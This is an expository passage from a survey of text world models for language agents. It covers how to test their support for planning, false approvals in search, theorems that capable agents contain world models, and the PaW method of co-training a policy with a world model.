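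States also differ in importance. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with cliff walking, a standard reinforcement learning exercise. The usual version has a grid 12 cells wide and 4 high, with the start and goal in the bottom corners and a cliff filling the ten cells between them. The shortest safe path runs along the edge of the cliff.

The agent can move in four directions from each of 37 cells, so a model has 148 transitions to predict. Suppose one model treats the cliff as ordinary floor but gets everything else right. It is wrong about only 11 transitions, an accuracy of 93%, but its planner sends the agent off the cliff on the first move. Another model predicts that the agent can never move out of a cell in the top row. It is wrong about 34 transitions, an accuracy of 77%, but its planner still finds the shortest path. As with value equivalence, how much an error matters depends on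 the task. The second model could still be used to plan a route to a goal in the middle of the top row, but it would be useless to an agent that started in that row.

### Verifying, proposing and planning

Yang and colleagues argue that tests should therefore measure how well a model supports decisions. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the 31 text games described earlier, running each game 30 times. For every game, they wrote a program that produces a working plan, and checked it in 200 runs.

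In the *verification* test, the real game carries out the first part of the plan. The language model then predicts the results of the remaining actions, building on its own predictions. Its answer counts as correct if it gets the final score, whether the game is over, and whether the player has won all right. The model predicted the last 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the plan. Accuracy fell as this share grew, and the gap between the two models widened. GPT-4o did better in most games, especially those that depend on specific knowledge, such as how to build a campfire. Both models had more trouble predicting the score than whether the game was over or won.

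Longer plans were not always harder to verify. Finding the volume of a stone takes ten actions but was fairly easy to verify. Putting on a bandage takes only four, yet it was one of the games where GPT-4o-mini fell clearly behind.

In the *action proposal* test, the model suggests between one and ten actions at each state along the working plan. The researchers replaced each suggestion with the most similar valid action, usually from more than 500 options. A set of suggestions counts as correct if it then includes the plan's next action. With ten suggestions, GPT-4o included the right action almost every time in most games. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy dropped substantially in games with longer plans. These scores are a lower limit, because a different action might also have led to a win.

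The *planning* test combines the two abilities. The researchers run the first part of the original plan in the real game. The model then proposes an action, predicts its result, and proposes the next action from the predicted state, until it predicts that the game is over or has used twice as many steps as the original plan had left. The researchers then replay the actions in the real game. Success generally fell as the model's share of the plan grew. The two models did about equally well in short games when they had to plan only the last quarter, and GPT-4o was generally better in longer games. Results varied more from game to game than in the other tests, partly because the models sometimes gave answers in an invalid format.

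Yang and colleagues interpret these results as supporting their view that a language world model can make decisions without a separate policy. But with only one proposal per step, the model never compares alternatives. Its predictions affect the plan only by supplying the state for the next proposal. The test shows how well a model can act while keeping track of an imagined game, but not how well it would guide a search.

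The researchers broke down the action proposals by step and found that accuracy was extremely low at a few critical steps, which affected a game's difficulty more than the length of the plan did. Suppose a model picks the right action 99% of the time at nine steps of a plan and 20% of the time at the tenth. Its average accuracy is 91%, but it gets the whole plan right only 18% of the time. If it were right 91% of the time at every step, it would get the whole plan right 39% of the time. It would get a twenty-step plan right 82% of the time if its accuracy were 99% at every step. Average accuracy therefore overstates the reliability of long rollouts when accuracy varies within a plan, although it understates their reliability when accuracy varies across games.

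GPT-4o usually had the right action among its ten suggestions, so Yang and colleagues expect it would plan much better if it verified several candidates at critical steps before acting. To do this, it would have to recognize the candidates that fail.

### Plans that should fail

The verification test included only plans that work, so a model that approved every plan and always predicted the winning score would have made no errors. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how often the models reject good plans but not how often the models approve bad ones, and that this significantly limits what the results can show about search.

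False approvals are more serious than false rejections in search, as with the purchase checks in WebShop. A planner that wrongly rejects a working plan can often find another, but if it approves a plan that fails, it stops looking and the agent carries the plan out. A search also considers many more bad plans than good ones, so even a low rate of false approvals can mean that most approved plans fail. The table shows the share of approved plans that work, for a model that approves 90% of working plans.

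| Working plans among those considered | 5% of bad plans approved | 0.5% of bad plans approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 65% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 15% |

Huang and colleagues measured false approvals in TextWorld by letting agents of different strengths attempt 200 tasks inside a world model and then replaying their actions in the real game. The weakest agent, Qwen3-0.6B, completed none of the tasks in the real game, but the world model counted 85 of its attempts as successes. Training the world model with BehR lowered this to 19. GPT-5 completed all 200 tasks, and the original world model counted all 200 as successes, so testing with GPT-5 alone would not have revealed the problem.

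False approvals can also become more common as an agent adapts to a world model, because the agent learns to do what the model scores as successful, whether or not it works. Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, trained a shopping agent inside a world model of WebShop and replayed its attempts in the real shop. False successes, which succeeded in the model but failed in the shop, rose from 37 of 1,024 attempts after 30 rounds of training to 131 after 75 rounds. False failures, the reverse error, stayed between 8 and 12.

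Mao and colleagues then corrected one type of error at a time during further training. The agent succeeded 60.5% of the time when they corrected false successes, 52.5% when they corrected false failures, and 45.0% when they corrected neither. Correcting both gave 55.0%, less than correcting false successes alone, so chance probably accounts for some of these differences. The balance of errors also depends on the environment. In ALFWorld, they found 97 false failures and 45 false successes.

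Search can also favor plans whose cost the model underestimates. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) describes this effect in world models that predict visual features instead of text. In one case, the best plan's predicted cost kept falling as the search continued, but its real cost began to rise after the eleventh iteration. In 7 of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

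### A similar page that leads to a different decision

A prediction can also fail a planner by leaving out one important detail. Huang and colleagues removed either the needed product or irrelevant content from WebShop pages, and BERTScore and at least one other measure failed to detect the important omission. The table shows the altered pages' scores on other measures, where 1 is best.

| Measure | Irrelevant content missing | Needed product missing |
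|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement on the next action | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| BehR | 0.76 | 0.10 |

Word overlap and GPT-4o's judgment both rank the page on which the agent cannot continue higher, because most of its text is unchanged. Neither page is an exact match, so that measure does not distinguish a harmless omission from one that stops the agent. The two measures based on the agent's behavior rank the pages correctly, but the test favors these measures because Huang and colleagues chose the changes according to whether they would disrupt the next action.

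Whether a prediction preserves a decision also depends on which agent is deciding. BehR training raised the stricter consistency ratio for the Qwen3-8B shopping agent when the reference agent was also Qwen3-8B, but the ratio stayed at 34% when the reference agent was Ministral-3-8B.

Even a clear improvement in this ratio had little effect on planning. When the Qwen3-8B agent used the original world model to look ahead, its success rate in WebShop rose from 14.5% to 24.0%. With the BehR-trained model, it reached 25.5%, or three more tasks out of 200. For GPT-4o, results with the two world models differed by one task.

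### Success and understanding

Success at a task is also a poor measure of what an agent knows about its environment. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents Task2Quiz, in which an agent attempts a set of tasks in a TextWorld game and then answers questions about that game. The questions cover where objects are, which rooms connect and in which direction, which key fits which lock, and whether things are open or locked. Task2Quiz has 30 games, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions.

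GPT-5.1 completed 68.8% of the tasks and Qwen3-32B only 34.4%, but Qwen3-32B answered more of the quiz questions correctly, 58.6% compared with 50.2%. Adding a memory system raised Qwen3-32B's quiz score to 60.3% but lowered its task success to 18.3%. GLM-4.6's task success fell from 100% in the easiest games to much lower levels in harder ones, while its quiz scores stayed fairly stable.

Comparing GPT-5.1 with Qwen3-32B needs some caution because the two models in effect took different quizzes. A question counts as unanswerable for an agent that never had a chance to observe the relevant fact, so the expected answers depend on where each agent went. The questions also test knowledge of the environment more than prediction, because they are about the state of the game and not about what an action would change. Liu and colleagues found that agents did worst on properties they could discover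 only by trying something, such as whether a box is locked. They attribute this mainly to agents exploring little beyond what a task requires.

An agent can also succeed while using little information from its environment. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, wrote a script for ALFWorld that looks for an object by searching places in a fixed order, based on where objects of that type usually were in the training games. At each place it checks only whether the object is there, and once it has the object it follows a fixed routine. The script completed all 134 unseen games. A trained agent with 7 billion parameters completed 91.8% of them. It still completed 74.6% when the researchers deleted every observation, because the list of permitted commands revealed which objects were present. A high success rate in ALFWorld is therefore weak evidence that an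 agent can predict what its actions do.

### What a sound test would report

In their survey, Li and colleagues divide evaluations of text world models into four types: accuracy on single steps, consistency over many steps, preservation of the agent's behavior, and usefulness to the agent. The last three matter most for planning, but the results are easy to misread without the right comparisons.

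A sound test would feed the model its own predictions in rollouts of several lengths, then run the resulting plans in the real environment. It would report accuracy for each step as well as the average, because a high average over many easy steps can hide errors at a single critical one.

The test would also include plans that should fail, and report false approvals separately from false rejections. Yang and colleagues left such plans out because random sequences are obviously wrong and plausible failures take expertise to write. Based on Huang and colleagues' experiment, weak agents may be an easier source, since they produce many failing plans and running those plans in the real environment automatically shows which ones fail. The plans that a search ranks highest are another good source, because they are the ones an agent would carry out.

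A test can check whether an agent chooses the same action after seeing the predicted state as it does after seeing the real one. The test should use several agents and include states that an expert would not reach, since a search will visit many of those.

Comparisons of world models should use the same search method throughout. Yang and colleagues point out that a search can miss the best plan even if every prediction is correct, so the success rate of a complete system does not show whether the world model or the search failed. Running the same search with the true transitions instead of the model's predictions shows how much a better model could help.

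*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) reports a test of this kind in ALFWorld. A language model scored four possible actions, each with a short note, and the researchers changed only the notes. They tested 1,590 single decisions, for which a planning program had computed the best action, and 134 complete games. The table shows the results for Qwen3.8-27B.

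| Note about each action | Best action chosen | Games completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 81.3% |
| The model's own prediction | 85.2% | 90.3% |
| The true next observation | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| The model's prediction for a different action | 78.2% | 76.1% |
| What the agent last saw at that place | 85.3% | 87.3% |

The model's own predictions did not improve single decisions, but over complete games they helped about as much as the truth did. Accuracy does not explain this, since the agent found the object only 32% of the time when it went to a new place because the model had predicted the object would be there. The last note in the table contains no prediction but still produced two thirds of the gain, apparently by reminding the agent where it had already looked. If the researchers had compared only the first two rows, they could have credited prediction with the whole nine-point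 gain.

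## Whether a capable agent needs a separate world model

When Chen and Chen showed an ALFWorld agent its own predictions, its individual decisions did not improve, possibly because the knowledge behind the predictions was already influencing its choice of action. If so, it is unclear what a separate world model would add. Researchers disagree about this, partly because some use "separate" to mean a second network and others use it to mean a distinct prediction step that the same network can carry out.

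### The case for a separate model

Yann LeCun is the best-known advocate of a separate predictive model, which he made a central part of an agent's design in a 2022 position paper. According to *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026), LeCun argues that language models cannot form the structured representations that planning needs because they predict tokens rather than states of the world. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), takes an observation and an action and predicts a latent representation of the next observation. Like MuZero, it can leave out irrelevant details.

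Hu and Shu add that text is often a poor record of an environment. Writers leave out the circumstances they were in, and some things are inefficient to describe in words. Describing every small difference between two leaves could take a long paragraph, while a small picture shows them at once. Hu and Shu also argue that ordinary language-model reasoning lacks an explicit state, a simulation of future states, a reward for judging those states, and a way to balance exploring new options against pursuing promising ones.

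Hu and Shu propose an "agent model" made up of a goal, a belief about the current state, a world model and a planner. A language model can implement any of these parts, so the proposal does not require a second network. Their main example, RAP, uses one language model throughout. Hu and Shu therefore want prediction to be a separate step, while LeCun wants a different kind of model.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that requiring a world model for reasoning confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs. Mathematics and logic puzzles have explicit rules, so a system can reason about them without having learned how the physical world behaves. This is a good reply to a claim about reasoning in general, but it is less helpful for an agent working in a kitchen or a company database, where the prompt doesn't contain all the rules.

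Probability theory does not require two networks either. Zhu points out that a policy and a dynamics model are two parts of one joint distribution. For a history h, an action a and the next observation o′,

p(a, o′ | h) = π(a | h) · p(o′ | h,a)

A single network that learns the left side of the equation has learned both factors on the right. But an agent trained only to choose good actions is trained directly on just the first factor. A 2025 theorem addresses whether it must also learn something equivalent to the second.

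### What an agent's choices reveal

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned its environment's transition probabilities. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent observes them fully, that the transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

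A goal in the theorem is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which might be to reach a state in the next step or at some later time. The *depth* n is the number of sub-goals. Goals can also offer alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent has a *failure rate* of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.5, it must succeed at least half as often as an ideal agent.

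The robot's choice between repairing the machine and finding an engineer gives some information about which is more likely to work. Richens and colleagues turn such choices into a measurement by offering the agent a series of bets on one transition. Suppose a kitchen drawer sticks, and a pull opens it 70% of the time. The agent must pull the closed drawer ten times. Its first action commits it to the drawer opening either at most r times or more than r times.

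| r | Chance of at most r | Chance of more than r | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | more than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | more than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | at most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | at most 8 |

An ideal agent switches its bet at r = 7. An observer who knows nothing about the drawer can conclude from this switch that the probability lies between about 0.64 and 0.74. With a hundred pulls, the range would be only about 0.01 wide. A less competent agent's choices reveal the probability less precisely. If δ is 0.4, the agent may still bet on "more than 7", because a 38% chance of success is more than 60% of the best available chance, but it cannot make the same mistake at r = 8.

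Repeating this procedure for every state, action and next state produces a complete transition function. If P is a true probability and P̂ is the estimate, the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

Each pull adds two sub-goals, one for the attempt and one for its result, and the opening bet adds one more. The table applies the bound to the drawer.

| Pulls | Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
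|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

Goals with more steps can make up for a high failure rate. For example, an agent that reaches only a tenth of the ideal success rate on goals of a hundred pulls must know as much about the drawer as an ideal agent must know for goals of ten pulls.

The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If a mug breaks in 1% of attempts to pick it up, the error bound for an ideal agent at depth 21 is about 0.03. This is larger than the 1% risk, so the agent may not account for the risk at all. Planners may need to consider such rare events when, as with a broken mug, the damage can't be undone.

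Success at goals that end after a single step does not guarantee that an agent has a world model. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal at all such goals, yet nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices. To open the drawer on the next step, an agent only has to know that pulling works better than pushing, not how often either works.

### Containing a model and using one

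*General agents need world models* proves that an observer can reconstruct the transition function from the agent's policy. "Contain" describes this result better than "need", the word used in the conference proceedings title. Richens and colleagues state that the theorem does not show that the agent uses a world model to plan.

The air-travel policy in Lee and colleagues' work, for example, is a table of best next stops. If the entry for traveling from Oslo to Rome is "Rome", there must be a direct flight, so anyone with the table can draw the complete flight map. But a traveler can follow the table without drawing the map. The policy contains a world model in the theorem's sense, although nothing in it predicts where a flight will land.

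Tree search needs predictions on demand, and reconstructing them from an agent's choices is slow. Richens and colleagues tested the reconstruction in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, which has 2,000 transition probabilities. At 50 questions per probability, the full procedure would take 100,000 questions. Even one ALFWorld kitchen has vastly more than 20 possible states.

It is also doubtful whether any particular language model meets the theorem's assumptions. Agents in ALFWorld cannot see inside closed cabinets, and a purchase in WebShop ends the task, so the agent cannot return to an earlier state. A bigger problem is that the theorem assumes competence across a broad range of goals, which a high score on one family of tasks does not establish. For example, the script that completed all 134 unseen ALFWorld games would be useless for betting on how often a drawer sticks.

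Results from the test environment suggest that the conclusion may hold under weaker conditions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the theorem's bound meaningless, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents mastered deeper goals. However, the environment was small and fully observable, and the agents had learned from samples of its transitions.

### Replies and extensions

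Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the worst-case assumption with an average one and allows the agent to act partly at random. If the agent loses little on average across the bets, its choices still determine an approximately correct transition function. The result covers what would happen if the agent took a given action, which is what a planner needs, but not what would have happened on a past occasion if the agent had acted differently. For example, someone who knows exactly how often pulling and pushing open a drawer still cannot say whether a push would have opened it on a day when a pull failed.

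*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to hidden states, provided that δ is below one half. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. The agent needs to know the right probability only when it makes its opening bet. After that, it can do no better than move at random until it has made the required attempts, and it may succeed without noticing. Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd, and that an agent with goals about observations would not need to know the underlying world. It is also unclear how an agent that could not see the drawer would have learned how often it sticks.

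Nayebi instead asks what an agent must remember when its tests concern observations. Different hidden dynamics can produce the same observable behavior, so the agent's choices may not identify the true transition function. But if two histories lead to clearly different predictions, a successful agent must distinguish them in memory. For example, an agent looking for an egg must remember whether it has already looked in the fridge and found it empty. This requirement is closer to the belief in a POMDP than to a full world model.

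Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether a realistic agent can have a uniform failure rate. They prove that, for any imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and goal, and any δ below 1, there is some deeper goal on which the agent's failure rate exceeds δ. This does not contradict Richens and colleagues, who fix a maximum depth in advance. But such an agent's failure rate will eventually rise as goals get deeper, so it cannot move down a column of the table above indefinitely.

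Lu, Wu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. If the agent bets well on a transition, its implied estimate for that transition must be close to the truth, even if its estimates for other transitions are wrong. At a depth of 100, their bound on the error is 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the earlier theorem. In a maze with 625 states, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both steps depended on certified transitions, but it often went around in circles on a similar task that depended on uncertified ones.

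The procedure is limited in practice because whoever certifies a transition must already know its true probability or have a good estimate of it. Also, the agent in the maze planned with an explicit model built from its experience, so the experiment recovered knowledge that the researchers had put there. Still, it is more realistic to expect language agents to have local knowledge than a complete world model, because they predict some parts of a website well and others badly.

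*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) similarly proves that an agent that can carry out a broad set of language instructions must contain a partial world model, covering the actions that serve those instructions. In tabletop robotics tasks, searching with partial models involved fewer branches and earned higher rewards than using full world models. This is some evidence that a model extracted from an agent can be useful for search.

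### Every language model as a world model

Dubois offers a much shorter argument that language models are already world models. Let the state be all the text so far, and let the only action be to add one token. The transition function is then

T(s,a) = s followed by a

Every language model that generates text one token at a time fits this description, so Dubois concludes that language models are a special case of world models.

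The embedding is formally correct, but it contains no information about an external environment. If the text is "The agent opens the fridge and sees" and the next token is "an", the new state is the same text with "an" added, whether the fridge holds an egg or is empty. A program that types random words has the same transition function and never makes an error in it. As Dubois acknowledges, the transition is trivial and all the content is in the policy that chooses the tokens.

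Predicting what is in the fridge requires grouping the tokens differently, with "open fridge" as the agent's action and the words that follow as the environment's response. The model's probabilities for the response define a second transition function, which can be wrong. Li and colleagues use "text world model" to mean this second kind of function. The formal argument cannot show that a language model predicts the environment's responses accurately.

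Dubois also argues there is no sharp line between language models and JEPA. Some models predict several tokens at once, others predict a summary of the text to come, and others predict their own next internal state. All of these can learn from ordinary text. JEPA needs records of observations, actions and results, and Dubois estimates that about a billion such samples exist, compared with some ten trillion tokens of text. This shortage is a serious obstacle for robots but a smaller one for text environments, because every terminal session or web agent run records actions along with their results.

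### States inside the network

Dubois's more substantial evidence comes from inside the networks. Othello-GPT is a small transformer that learned to continue records of the board game Othello, given only as lists of moves. Researchers then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input, and recovered the state of the board with over 99% accuracy. Dubois argues that this answers LeCun's objection, because the tokens are only the interface to a model of the world inside the network.

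The result shows that next-token prediction can lead a network to represent a state that the text never describes. But a state is only one input to a transition function. Even if a probe shows that a network represents the microwave as closed, the agent still needs to know what will happen when it tries to put an egg inside. Richens and colleagues likewise distinguish recovering a representation of states from recovering the dynamics. They add that a trained probe can make it unclear whether the knowledge is in the network, the probe or the combination of the two.

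In Othello, the moves completely determine the board, so one could predict a transition by giving the network a hypothetical move and reading the resulting board with the probe. In a kitchen, knowing the agent's actions is not enough to predict what is in the fridge.

A network can also predict well without a coherent model of the whole environment. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always produced legal turns, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from those turns contained many roads that do not exist. When the researchers forced detours, the models' routes often failed. In a later study, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer that predicted planetary orbits well, but when they trained it further to predict forces, it did not apply Newton's law of gravity. The failures on detours matter most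 for planning, because a search regularly leaves the routes that people usually take.

### Training the agent to predict

Researchers can also train an agent to predict the results of its actions instead of waiting for this ability to emerge. Two methods from 2025 do this in a separate stage before the agent learns to act. In Early Experience, an agent tries its own alternatives to an expert's actions and learns to predict the state each one leads to, then learns to imitate the expert. The method needs no rewards, and it improved on imitation alone across eight environments. Dyna-Think trains a model to simulate the result of an intended action as part of its reasoning. On computer-use tasks, it matched the best of several attempts by DeepSeek-R1 while generating about half as many tokens.

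Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, do without the extra stage. Their method, PaW, uses the runs that an agent already produces during reinforcement learning. Each step of a run contains an action and the observation that followed. Ordinary training uses the action and the reward, while PaW also trains the same network to predict the observation:

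total loss = reinforcement learning loss + λ · prediction loss

The weight λ is 1 minus the agent's average share of the maximum reward on a task, so prediction counts for less as the agent improves. If eight attempts earn a quarter of the possible reward on average, λ is 0.75. PaW also skips the quarter of steps at which the agent was most certain what to do.

If the model gives the correct token a probability p, standard training adjusts that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. PaW's prediction loss adjusts it in proportion to p(1 − p) and ignores tokens whose probability is already above 0.2. For an unpredictable product name with a probability of 1%, the adjustment is a hundred times smaller than in standard training, so training puts little weight on memorizing names and random numbers.

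Lu, Lin and colleagues tested whether the gain came from learning what actions do. The table shows success rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| PaW | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| PaW with actions and observations shuffled | 72.2% | 61.2% |
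| PaW with random tokens as observations | 69.8% | 60.8% |
| PaW with the standard prediction loss | 68.5% | 57.2% |

Shuffling keeps the text of the observations but breaks the link between each action and its result, and most of the gain disappears. This is stronger evidence than Qwen-AgentWorld's warm-up result, which had no such control. The last row shows that predicting everything can hurt, since the agent trained with the standard loss did worse than one with no prediction training.

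PaW's benefit on WebShop shrank as the models grew, from 8.0 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 4.0 at 7 billion and 2.4 at 14 billion. The benefit was largest where reinforcement learning had almost completely failed. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded 4.0% of the time after ordinary training, because nearly all of its attempts earned no reward, which left little to compare. With PaW it reached 62.2%, since even a failed attempt shows what its actions did. The 1.5-billion-parameter agent also improved from 66.7% to 76.3% on household environments it had not seen. The extra training took about 2% more time and memory. Lu, Lin and colleagues note that they tested fairly simple tasks and that PaW learns to predict only one step at a time.

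After training, the PaW agent chooses actions without writing out predictions or comparing imagined futures. Learning to predict can therefore make an agent more capable even if it doesn't explicitly look ahead when it acts. The experiment does not show whether the agent internally uses something like a prediction before acting, or whether the training only gave it better internal features.

An explicit world model has advantages even if it does not raise the agent's success rate. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) observes that current agents have partial world models scattered across prompts, network weights, stored records and tools, which makes them hard to inspect or update. If a company changes one of its rules, an agent that learned the old rule in training may need retraining, or at least a reminder in its prompt, while a coded simulator may need only one corrected line. But the agent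 also has to use the explicit model well, and most of the agents that Qian and colleagues tested gained nothing from an exact simulator.
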